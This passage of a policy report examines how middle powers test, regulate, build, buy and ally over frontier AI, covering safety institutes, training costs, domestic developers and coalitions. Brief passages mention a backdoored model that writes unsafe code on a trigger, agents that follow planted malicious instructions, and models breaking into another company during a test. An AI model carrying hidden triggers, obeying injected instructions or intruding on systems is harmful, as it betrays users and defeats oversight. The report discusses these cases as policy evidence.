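| Australia | Early 2026 | Industry department | A$29.9 million | Advice to existing regulators |

Singapore, Canada and Australia have announced roughly £70 million between them, well below what Britain added in a single Budget. None of the five institutes can block a release. They also have less early access to frontier models than the British institute, so work on published models suits them better. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise with other countries' institutes that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Korean and Swahili. The testers needed nobody's permission, and they found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, which developers in California might easily overlook.

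The institutes cooperate through a network that governments agreed to form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, then renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator.

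The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of the American institute, so the change probably made it easier for Washington to stay. Members can also compare measurements without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would publish best practice on testing at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes further British guidance from October.

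### What governments and companies promised at summits

| Forum | Main commitment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognise serious risks; leading companies accept government testing | Regular scientific reports on AI risk; testing took place but stayed voluntary |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies promise safety frameworks, and not to release models whose risks exceed set limits | About a dozen developers had published frameworks by late 2025; each sets its own limits |
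| Paris, 2025 | About 60 signatories support open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Britain and the United States did not sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations support sharing AI's benefits; companies promise data on use and tests in more languages | No outside check on whether companies comply |
| Hiroshima Process, from 2023 | G7 code of conduct with 11 actions for developers | 20 organisations filed reports in the first round, in 2025; nobody audits them |
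| Military AI summits, from 2023 | Lawful use and human involvement | Support fell by nearly half in 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy | Binds only states that ratify it; exempts national security |

Middle powers hosted or led all of these except the last, which came from an organisation of 46 European states. At Bletchley in 2023, Britain got China and the United States to agree to the same declaration, which few other governments could have done at the time. Japan started the Hiroshima Process when it chaired the G7, and persuaded American developers to answer the same public questions as Japanese developers.

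The Seoul commitments, in which AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, had the most effect on companies. Outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, and California's SB 53 has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The summit was only partly responsible, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written versions before it. California could impose this requirement because many of the companies are based there.

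The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The declarations at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 each received more than 60 endorsements. At A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and neither the United States nor China did (Ariga 2026, in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*). Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, thinks that states fear accepting limits their rivals reject, and that some are unsure about their future relations with Washington or Beijing.

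The US military aims to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. Ariga proposes that American allies make common testing standards a condition for taking part in joint projects and supply chains. This would give the standards some force, but a government that needs American weapons would find it hard to refuse a system that failed the tests.

The Council of Europe convention is legally the strongest text in the table, but it is one of the least useful for controlling frontier developers because it mainly covers how public authorities use AI and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, none from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia.

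### Twenty sets of rules, few of them binding

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a mapping of twenty jurisdictions based on laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills. They recorded individual provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule, which distinguishes these gaps from missing data.

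Sixteen of the twenty have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Eleven cover all four at least nominally, but only five have more than one provision on each. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions on what people do with a system outnumber limits on what it can do by nearly four to one, so regulators usually have to wait until someone causes harm before they can act.

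The study measures written rules, not enforcement, and one enforceable duty on developers can matter more than twenty recommendations, so the 22 per cent figure doesn't show how well countries protect people. It does show that many governments have set up bodies to study models but have given almost none of them the power to act on what they find.

### Can outside expertise become a standard?

The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can usefully close this gap. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, rules made by countries outside the AI frontier were always marginal and are now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control of AI as a national interest, and foreign technology rules now draw political attention in Washington. Leicht would have middle powers concentrate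 on how people use AI within their own countries.

A developer may apply a strict foreign rule everywhere because running two versions of a model is expensive. This happened with EU privacy law, which led companies to rebuild their data systems worldwide. The effect is weaker for AI if the rule requires only documents, since a company can give the EU a longer risk report and sell the same model elsewhere. A rule that requires changes to the model itself could have more effect abroad, and some scholars think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such changes.

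Another reply comes from Tran, who argues, partly by comparison with medicine, that certifying and auditing AI brings influence. Drug regulators often approve a treatment before anyone fully understands how it works, because they trust trials, inspections and monitoring after approval. Middle powers could earn similar trust where the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims. The comparison is useful, but drug companies submit to trials because regulators can keep their products off the market, and the British institute has testers but lacks that power.

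British expertise has nevertheless begun to set standards. The American government used a British test, The Last Ones, to judge a Chinese model. If the test becomes a normal part of American reviews, Britain will have helped decide what counts as a dangerous hacking ability, even when its own testers lack access to models. That influence would last only while British tests remain hard for the best models, which already finish The Last Ones more often than not.

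Some people in Britain want legally binding rules. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie asks the government to keep Labour's 2024 promise of a law on the most powerful models. A parliamentary committee has written to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments are still enough after OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026.

A law requiring a British test before release would probably work in ordinary times, because the main developers already submit to one. In a dispute like September's, a company might have to choose between complying with the White House and selling in Britain, which makes up only about 3 per cent of the world economy. It would most likely release the model elsewhere, and British users would go without it. As a smaller first step, ministers could refuse to buy any frontier model for hospitals, ministries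 or the armed forces until the institute had tested it.

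## Should a middle power build its own models or adopt foreign ones?

A government that tests or regulates foreign models still depends on the companies that build them. It could instead support a domestic developer, or accept the dependence and concentrate on using AI well. The choice depends largely on what a frontier model costs to build, and some widely used estimates have proved misleading.

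### What the frontier costs

In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic's figures from 4 December 2026 suggest that a strong model can be much cheaper. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders had generally overestimated its training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

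Assume that a modern processor performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $4 an hour. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations then costs:

- 10<sup>26</sup> / 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>11</sup> seconds ≈ 28 million processor-hours
- 28 million × $4 ≈ $110 million

South Korea's planned frontier project has about thirty times as much money. The estimate also fits an earlier correction from Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025), that put the training cost of Claude Sonnet 3.7 at a few tens of millions of dollars. Mythos and Fable may have cost more, since a commenter on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" Claude models allows exceptions.

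But the final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's costs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is an annual rate of about $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Some of this money goes to serving customers, and much of the rest to experiments and failed attempts. A $110 million training run is less than 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's $40 billion annual rate.

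Owning the hardware is expensive too. Woodward and Rogoyski use 100,000 GPUs as their working unit of frontier AI. That many GPUs would need about half a gigawatt at the power per chip planned for Noetra's cluster in Japan, and would cost about $20 billion at Woodward and Rogoyski's price of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt. A state could rent instead, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

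Access to a foreign model is easier to get than the research methods behind it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) separates pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. Three Claude Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later training evidently made much of the difference, and companies publish little about how they do it.

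An older CNAS study estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, if this year's best model costs $1 billion to develop, including research, matching it next year would cost about $250 million. If the cost of developing the best models keeps growing 2 to 3.5 times a year, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, next year's best model would cost $2 billion to $3.5 billion, or 8 to 14 times as much. A determined state can therefore afford to match last year's best model but not this year's, as long as newer methods reach its researchers through publications, open-weight models or people who change jobs.

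Anthropic's figures also weaken the case for the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations that California and some researchers use to identify frontier models. McCandlish recommends 10<sup>25</sup> for regulation. The lower threshold would cover more strong models but also more weak ones, such as SK Telecom's first contest model, which used about 10<sup>25</sup> operations and was far from the frontier.

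### Can home-grown developers pay their way?

| Developer | Annual revenue rate | Valuation | Customers | Compute | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, Toronto | $240 million in 2025 | C$35.7 billion ($25.5 billion), October 2026 | 300 | About $1.2 billion to invest in Canada by 2030 | Its own, mainly for businesses; behind the frontier |
| Mistral, Paris | Over $400 million, February 2026 | Over €21 billion, September 2026 | More than 125 large companies | €1.2 billion for data centres in Sweden | Its own, many of them open-weight; behind the frontier |
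| Sakana AI, Tokyo | Not published | About $2.65 billion, November 2025 | Mainly Japanese banks and companies | Partly state-subsidised | Mostly adapts and combines others' models |
| Aleph Alpha, Heidelberg | Not published | Merging with Cohere | German public bodies and industry | No large cluster | Left the race in 2024 |
| Anthropic, for scale | $81 billion, October 2026 | Nearly $1.3 trillion, November 2026 | – | Almost $40 billion a year | At the frontier |

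*'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere's recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September, according to the latest figures, from its October funding round. Even if that growth had started from the $240 million reported for 2025, Cohere's recurring revenue would now be about $640 million a year. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion as of 31 October, more than 120 times as much (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

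Investors still value Cohere at 40 or more times its revenue, compared with about 16 times for Anthropic after its stock-market debut (*Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?*, 2026). They must expect Cohere to grow very fast, and some may also expect governments to keep it in business.

The Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which promised to stay Canadian, according to *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026). At the new valuation, that would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company, too little to control it. The promise to keep the headquarters in Canada is therefore worth more to Ottawa than its shareholder votes, if the promise is enforceable. Cohere (2026) presents itself as a supplier of sovereign AI to governments and regulated industries, but its investors include Nvidia and Schwarz Group, the German owner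 of Lidl.

Aleph Alpha had raised about $520 million and was Germany's main hope for a national AI developer. In mid-2024 it stopped building foundation models and turned to software for making chatbots and other applications, The Logic reports. In April 2026 it announced a merger with Cohere, whose shareholders were to get about 90 per cent of the combined company. Fortune (2026) described the merger as a middle-power alliance against American and Chinese dominance. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls it an acquisition in all but name, which is more accurate. Germany kept a share in a developer whose head office is in Canada.

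Mistral is in a stronger position. It aimed to reach $1 billion in recurring revenue by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that the company raised €3 billion in September from investors led by Samsung. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead the round. The €3 billion would cover about a month of Anthropic's compute spending.

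### How they survive behind the frontier

These companies mostly sell control over the model to customers who would accept a somewhat weaker one. With private deployment, a bank runs the model on its own computers and doesn't send its data outside. Cohere designed its Command A model, released in 2025, to run on only two GPUs. A customer with its own copy could also keep using the model during a cutoff like the one in June.

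Governments are natural customers for AI developers in middle powers. The French armed forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. Demand for local-language models brings in other business. Cohere built a Japanese model with Fujitsu, and Mistral has one for Arabic and South Asian languages. Mistral also rents out computing capacity, and Aleph Alpha's software can run other companies' models. Sakana's researchers have published methods for merging existing models and for having several models work on one problem. These methods need far less computing than training a new model.

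The growth figures probably overstate independent demand. ASML is both a customer of Mistral and one of its largest investors, and Bell is in a similar position at Cohere. These may be good contracts, but an investor has more reason than other buyers to choose the company's product. A better sign of independent demand would be if a bank or hospital with no stake in the developer compared the model with a free Chinese one and then renewed its contract.

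### What foreign buyers took away and what they left

A middle power that succeeds in growing an AI company may still lose it to a foreign buyer. The record is mixed:

| Company | Buyer and approximate price | What went abroad | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Britain | Google, £400 million, 2014 | Control of the research and the models | Headquarters and much of the staff |
| Arm, Britain | SoftBank, £24 billion, 2016 | Ownership, and later the stock-market listing | Headquarters and chip designers |
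| Element AI, Canada | ServiceNow, $230 million, 2020 | Technology and patents | A research laboratory in Montreal |
| Mellanox, Israel | Nvidia, $6.9 billion, 2020 | Profits from its networking technology | Thousands of engineering jobs |
| Graphcore, Britain | SoftBank, $600 million, 2024 | Ownership of its AI chip designs | Headquarters in Bristol |
| Manus, Singapore | Meta, over $2 billion, 2025 | Control, until China intervened | Little say over the outcome |

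When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Britain lost control of the company but gained a laboratory with far more money than British investors would have provided. Former staff have also founded companies elsewhere. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, was a researcher at DeepMind in Paris. DeepMind would probably have remained much smaller without Google's computers, so it is wrong to count everything it has done since the sale as a British loss.

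Israel made a similar exchange when Nvidia bought Mellanox, which made equipment that links processors so that thousands can work on one model. Nvidia's networking business, built largely on that technology, had revenue of $8.2 billion in one quarter of 2025, more than Nvidia had paid for Mellanox. Nvidia employs thousands of people in Israel, who pay tax there, but the profits go to Nvidia's shareholders.

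SoftBank promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British staff within five years. It kept the promise, but about six months after it expired, Arm announced that it might cut up to 15 per cent of its workforce, mainly in Britain and the United States. SoftBank listed Arm in New York in 2023, although the British government had lobbied for London.

Element AI and Graphcore both reportedly sold for less than they had raised. They needed customers, so blocking the sales would not have saved them. Graphcore asked the British government in 2023 to spend part of its new computing budget on British chips, but the Isambard-AI supercomputer uses Nvidia's. The £150 million ministers have since set aside for novel chips might have helped Graphcore if it had come three years earlier.

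Manus, a company that makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December. China opened a review, and in April 2026 it prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Singapore had attracted the company's headquarters, but the Chinese government still claimed authority over technology and people from China.

### Why screening laws miss the problem

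Most advanced economies can block foreign purchases that threaten national security. Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Canada can review a foreign investment of any size on security grounds. Singapore's 2024 law applies to companies the government designates as critical.

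These laws are mainly designed to stop hostile buyers. Britain's Act was in force when SoftBank bought Graphcore, and the sale went through because Japan is a friendly country. But the June 2026 directive also came from a friendly country. A government that wants to keep control of a developer would need a wider test that covers what the buyer's home government could order the buyer to do. Such a test would also make it harder for founders to raise money, because investors are put off when a company may not be able to be sold.

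A buyer can also acquire a company's staff and technology without buying any shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI company, including its British co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company with new managers and a different business. If a buyer did this to Cohere, the shares would stay in Canadian hands, but the buyer would have taken most of what made them valuable.

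Some laws cover part of such a deal. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it. British ministers can also examine licences, and in 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a Chinese company. But businesses don't have to report licences in advance, and a democracy can hardly forbid engineers to change jobs. China reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during its review. Democracies have to persuade people to stay by offering interesting work, enough compute and shares that may become valuable.

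### The case for adoption first

Anton Leicht and Dean Ball (2026) think middle powers should not compete on models at all. In *The Race Worth Winning*, they argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a similar case for Britain and Canada. This argument depends on several claims, some stronger than others.

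One argument against building domestic models is that middle powers cannot keep up at the frontier. The spending figures support this, although Anthropic's December disclosure shows that the obstacle has more to do with research and experience than with the price of a single training run. A small team with a better method could still catch up, but a finance ministry should not base its budget on that possibility.

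Another argument for adopting foreign models is that countries gain more from using a general-purpose technology than from inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding supports this with historical examples in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led in many of the chemical inventions of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through far more industries, and its economy pulled ahead. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding attributes the difference largely to education, because the United States trained many ordinary engineers who could apply the new technology.

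According to current figures, a country can use AI widely without building it. Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the UAE and 61 per cent in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 28 per cent in the United States. But these figures count users without measuring what they achieve. An office worker who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who uses one to redesign a production line, so the UAE's lead is weak evidence about its productivity.

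RUSI adds that a model near the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. This is plausible, since poor data, old software and untrained staff usually hold such projects back more than the model does. RUSI's claim is weaker for cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model may find a flaw before the defender does.

Adoption also needs more customers and suppliers than Britain or Canada has alone. RUSI proposes that the two countries buy together, accept each other's tests and let AI specialists move freely between them. A Toronto start-up could then sell to British hospitals without repeating every approval. This would be more useful than another agreement to explore AI, and it would not require US permission.

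The weakest assumption in the case for adoption is that foreign models will remain available. Leicht and Ball published their paper four months before the June directive, so it could not take the directive into account. Ding's historical cases do not settle the question either, because a factory that had bought an American machine tool could keep using it whatever the American government later decided, whereas a company that rents a closed model could lose access to it.

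### How serious are the objections?

The damage from losing access depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open ones. Suppose an open model gives a company 80 per cent of the benefit it gets from Fable. If the company can switch at once, it loses 20 per cent of the benefit during an 18-day cutoff, or about 1 per cent of the year's total. If it has no substitute, it loses about 5 per cent of the year's total. If the cutoff is permanent, a company that can switch still loses 20 per cent every year.

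For most businesses, a brief cutoff is a nuisance, and a reserve model removes most of the harm. A cutoff is more serious for a hospital that cannot stop for 18 days or a government trying to repair software before someone attacks it. Governments should spend most of their sovereignty money on services like these.

A second objection to adopting foreign models is that the profits flow abroad. Japan's government expects a 2 per cent gain from faster adoption, which in an economy of roughly ¥650 trillion would be worth ¥13 trillion a year, about twice the country's digital deficit. Even if AI doubled that deficit, Japan would keep about half of the gain. It would keep less only if a few suppliers could raise their prices freely, which competition among American developers and free models from China currently make difficult.

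The loss of skills is harder to measure and may matter more. A country whose engineers have never trained a model will struggle to judge what it is buying, test it for dangers or fix an open model that behaves badly. But engineers can learn much of this without building a frontier model, as Singapore's SEA-LION team did on a modest research budget. The improvement between the Claude Sonnet models also suggests that a team can achieve a great deal after pretraining, even if it gets the pretrained model from someone else.

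### Running open-weight models at home

Most middle powers could therefore use the best foreign models for ordinary work and keep an open-weight model running on domestic computers. The hardware is affordable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. That fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia B300 processors, which costs roughly half a million dollars. The 2,300 processors that a government might reserve at a site like Loughton could run nearly 290 copies of the model.

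Open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. In the British institute's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got about as far in July 2026 as Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February. This is one test of one skill, and frontier developers also have unreleased models. A five-month lag hardly matters for translating letters, but in cyber security, where the institute found abilities doubling in less than five months, it could leave defenders using open models with half the ability of attackers using closed ones.

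The strongest open models are Chinese. A ministry that runs one on its own machines sends no data to China, but the developer could have trained hidden behaviours into the model. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to write unsafe code only when its prompt contained a certain trigger, and that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has done this deliberately, but inspection cannot yet rule it out.

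More ordinary weaknesses are better documented. In 2025 the American government's testing centre found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The centre's parent department promotes American AI exports, so other countries should repeat the test. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot itself warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are unclear, and advises users to set explicit limits. An organisation that runs a model itself has to set these limits and provide the monitoring and filters that a closed provider would normally supply.

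A government can avoid Chinese models by choosing Mistral's, a Korean one or an open American model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, though these are usually less capable. Keeping such alternatives available is the best argument for giving public money to Cohere or Mistral. Each company is worth having, even if it doesn't beat Anthropic, as long as it keeps publishing or licensing models that its home country can run and stays close enough to the frontier that people would willingly use those models for a few months. Canada's agreement with Cohere covers the company's headquarters and data centres. If access to foreign models were cut off, Canadian hospitals would benefit more from the government having a right to keep and run Cohere's latest weights if the company were sold or stopped work.

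The reserve model also needs regular use, because prompts, software connections and safety checks written for Fable will not all work with Kimi K3 or a Mistral model. A hospital could move a small part of its routine work to the reserve each month. This would take staff time, but staff would find out what breaks while the main model is still available.

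## Should middle powers side with Washington, hedge or join forces?

A country that uses foreign models and keeps a reserve at home still has to decide which states to rely on. It can bandwagon, or align with one great power in return for protection or access. It can hedge by keeping ties with more than one power and building fallbacks, so that losing any one of them would not be ruinous. Or it can pool money, computers and purchasing with other middle powers, which many people have proposed since January 2026 but few governments have begun to do.

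### What alignment costs

The clearest case of bandwagoning is the UAE, which accepted limits on its dealings with China as part of its Stargate deal. Chatham House's February 2026 paper describes this as a choice made from strength, because Abu Dhabi had money and energy that Washington wanted. An aligned state gets advanced technology quickly and avoids the expense of developing its own or managing many suppliers.

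A middle power that sides with one superpower has few options if that superpower's priorities change. It may have to adopt the superpower's standards, and it loses access to the rival's technology and markets. Chatham House calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. It advises governments to agree in writing when the superpower may suspend that access, and to keep engineers who can judge foreign systems. The June directive showed why a written agreement matters, since no ally had one that limited Washington's right to suspend access.

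### Pax Silica

Washington's main offer to countries that want to align with it is Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. Hudson Institute (2026) dates the group's founding declaration to 12 December 2025. The United States signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and Qatar and the UAE joined next. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, while 35 countries had signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement.

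Pax Silica's signatories take on no binding duties. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), the declaration sets shared expectations about trusted suppliers, secure infrastructure, screening of foreign investment and protection of sensitive technology. Members also get access to joint investment projects, but there are few so far. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project for ports and customs in Panama, and notes that critics object to the absence of Canada and Mexico.

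The most ambitious Pax Silica project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports large demonstrations against it. The Philippines and Singapore were the only South-East Asian signatories by June. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* notes that Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia preferred binding trade agreements with the United States.

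The EU joined late because France at first opposed it, according to Brookings. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June and presented it as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. By then Europeans had been without Fable for 13 days, and they waited six more to get it back. The founding members had lost access too. Pax Silica may help a country that fears losing Chinese minerals, but membership has not protected any country from losing access to American models.

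### The draft letter and the San Francisco Declaration

In August, Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the draft, officials warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and wrote that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it.

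An American official told Reuters that the aim was to stop countries from also joining China's group. But the draft does not mention China, and Brookings points out that its wording could cover a purely European and Asian project. The draft is therefore relevant to every coalition proposal below, even if nobody sends it.

In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, risks to their freedom to regulate, and the term "superintelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers use it to mean a system far beyond human ability.

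Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India. Neither the EU nor any of its members signed. The signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications, and proposed five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions. One working group will cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks", which European officials could easily take as a request to loosen the AI Act.

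### China's alternative

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. By 9 November, China had become the first to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

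Kazakhstan signed Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and as of August it was the only country known to belong to both. It can take this risk because it mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American reactor operators received. Its published summary of the WAICO agreement includes no duty to share data, computing power or controlled technology, so for now the two memberships conflict more in politics than in practice. Indonesia is in a similar position, as it has a trade agreement with the United States and is a founding member of WAICO.

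None of the richer middle powers examined in earlier sections is among the named WAICO members. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia depend on the United States for defence, and a Chinese training programme offers them little.

### How a country hedges

These governments can still hedge in the technology they use. Singapore, the clearest case, signed both American declarations, yet its state-funded SEA-LION team has built on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

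A ministry that runs Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia processors in its own country depends on China and the United States for upgrades, but neither can switch off the running service. The ministry might also rent an American model for harder tasks and keep accounts with two cloud companies.

To make this useful, its engineers need applications they can move between suppliers. They package each application with the software it needs, store data in open formats, and send all requests through a single gateway where they can change the model.

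Chatham House warns that hedging requires skilled staff and strict purchasing rules. Otherwise, a country can become locked in to a supplier without having decided to. Hedging can also make every supplier's government suspicious. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run China's DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but withdrew the remarks a day later after attention from Washington. Running a Chinese model on American chips causes less trouble because the United States still controls the hardware.

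Access to Chinese models is becoming less certain. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If both powers restrict their best systems, hedging between them will protect a country's existing services but leave it with ageing models. This risk is the strongest reason for middle powers to build something together.

### Carney's speech and what Canada has signed

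Mark Carney made the best-known case for joint action at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He called the state of world politics "a rupture, not a transition" and argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a dominant one negotiates from weakness. He also argued that investing in resilience together would cost less than each country building its own fortress. On AI, he wanted democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". He favoured different coalitions for different problems over one large bloc.

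Canada has since signed several agreements of this kind, in addition to two with the EU from December 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes memoranda on AI and on digital credentials. The AI memorandum covers large computing infrastructure, company and university access to it, and models for public purposes such as monitoring extreme weather, according to Portugal Global's *European Union and Canada strengthen their digital partnership*.

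In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). By April, Canada had also issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) and a similar statement with Finland. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told The Logic that neither Canada nor Europe has the scale to compete alone. He cited the German software company SAP's partnership with Cohere, under which they jointly sell AI products, as the sort he wants to encourage.

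*Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) reports a more ambitious idea: before the Canada–EU summit in Montreal, Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted the two sides to outline a Middle Power Charter, modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Tapscott, a Canadian business author, would add an AI alliance in which each country keeps enough capacity to run essential services on its own and shares the rest.

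On 30 October Canadian and EU leaders launched a "Canada-EU Alliance for the Future". In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), they promise to work together on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", data and models. This covers part of the charter's agenda, but Canada and the EU already had a memorandum on much the same subjects. BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing ‘associate’ EU membership* (2026) reports that Canada was still negotiating a closer status with the EU. That status might eventually matter more to Canadian AI companies than the alliance if it opened European public contracts to them.

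### Five proposals

| Proposal | Cost | Members | Who would decide | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular sovereignty (Brookings) | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Europe, Japan and South Korea first | A supermajority of contributors; experts on technical matters | Shared computing, base models and data, mainly for industry |
| Allied frontier model (Leicht) | About $500 billion over four years | EU, UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand | A company with wide autonomy | A model at the frontier |
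| US-led allied project (MacAskill) | No agreed figure | United States and close allies | Washington, with votes for partners | Frontier models with allied access |
| "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion over three years in one version | European states and partners | A joint council or agency | Research, shared computing, perhaps models |
| AI Alliance for Middle Powers (Tapscott) | No figure | Canada, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others | Common rules; each state keeps its own base | Shared computing and open models |

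Governments have agreed to none of these. Brookings uses "modular" to mean that members would share only what needs scale, such as large training runs, and keep control of their own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls a system and may refuse a Chinese one however cheap it is. A small group could start with Noetra's work in Japan and admit others later.

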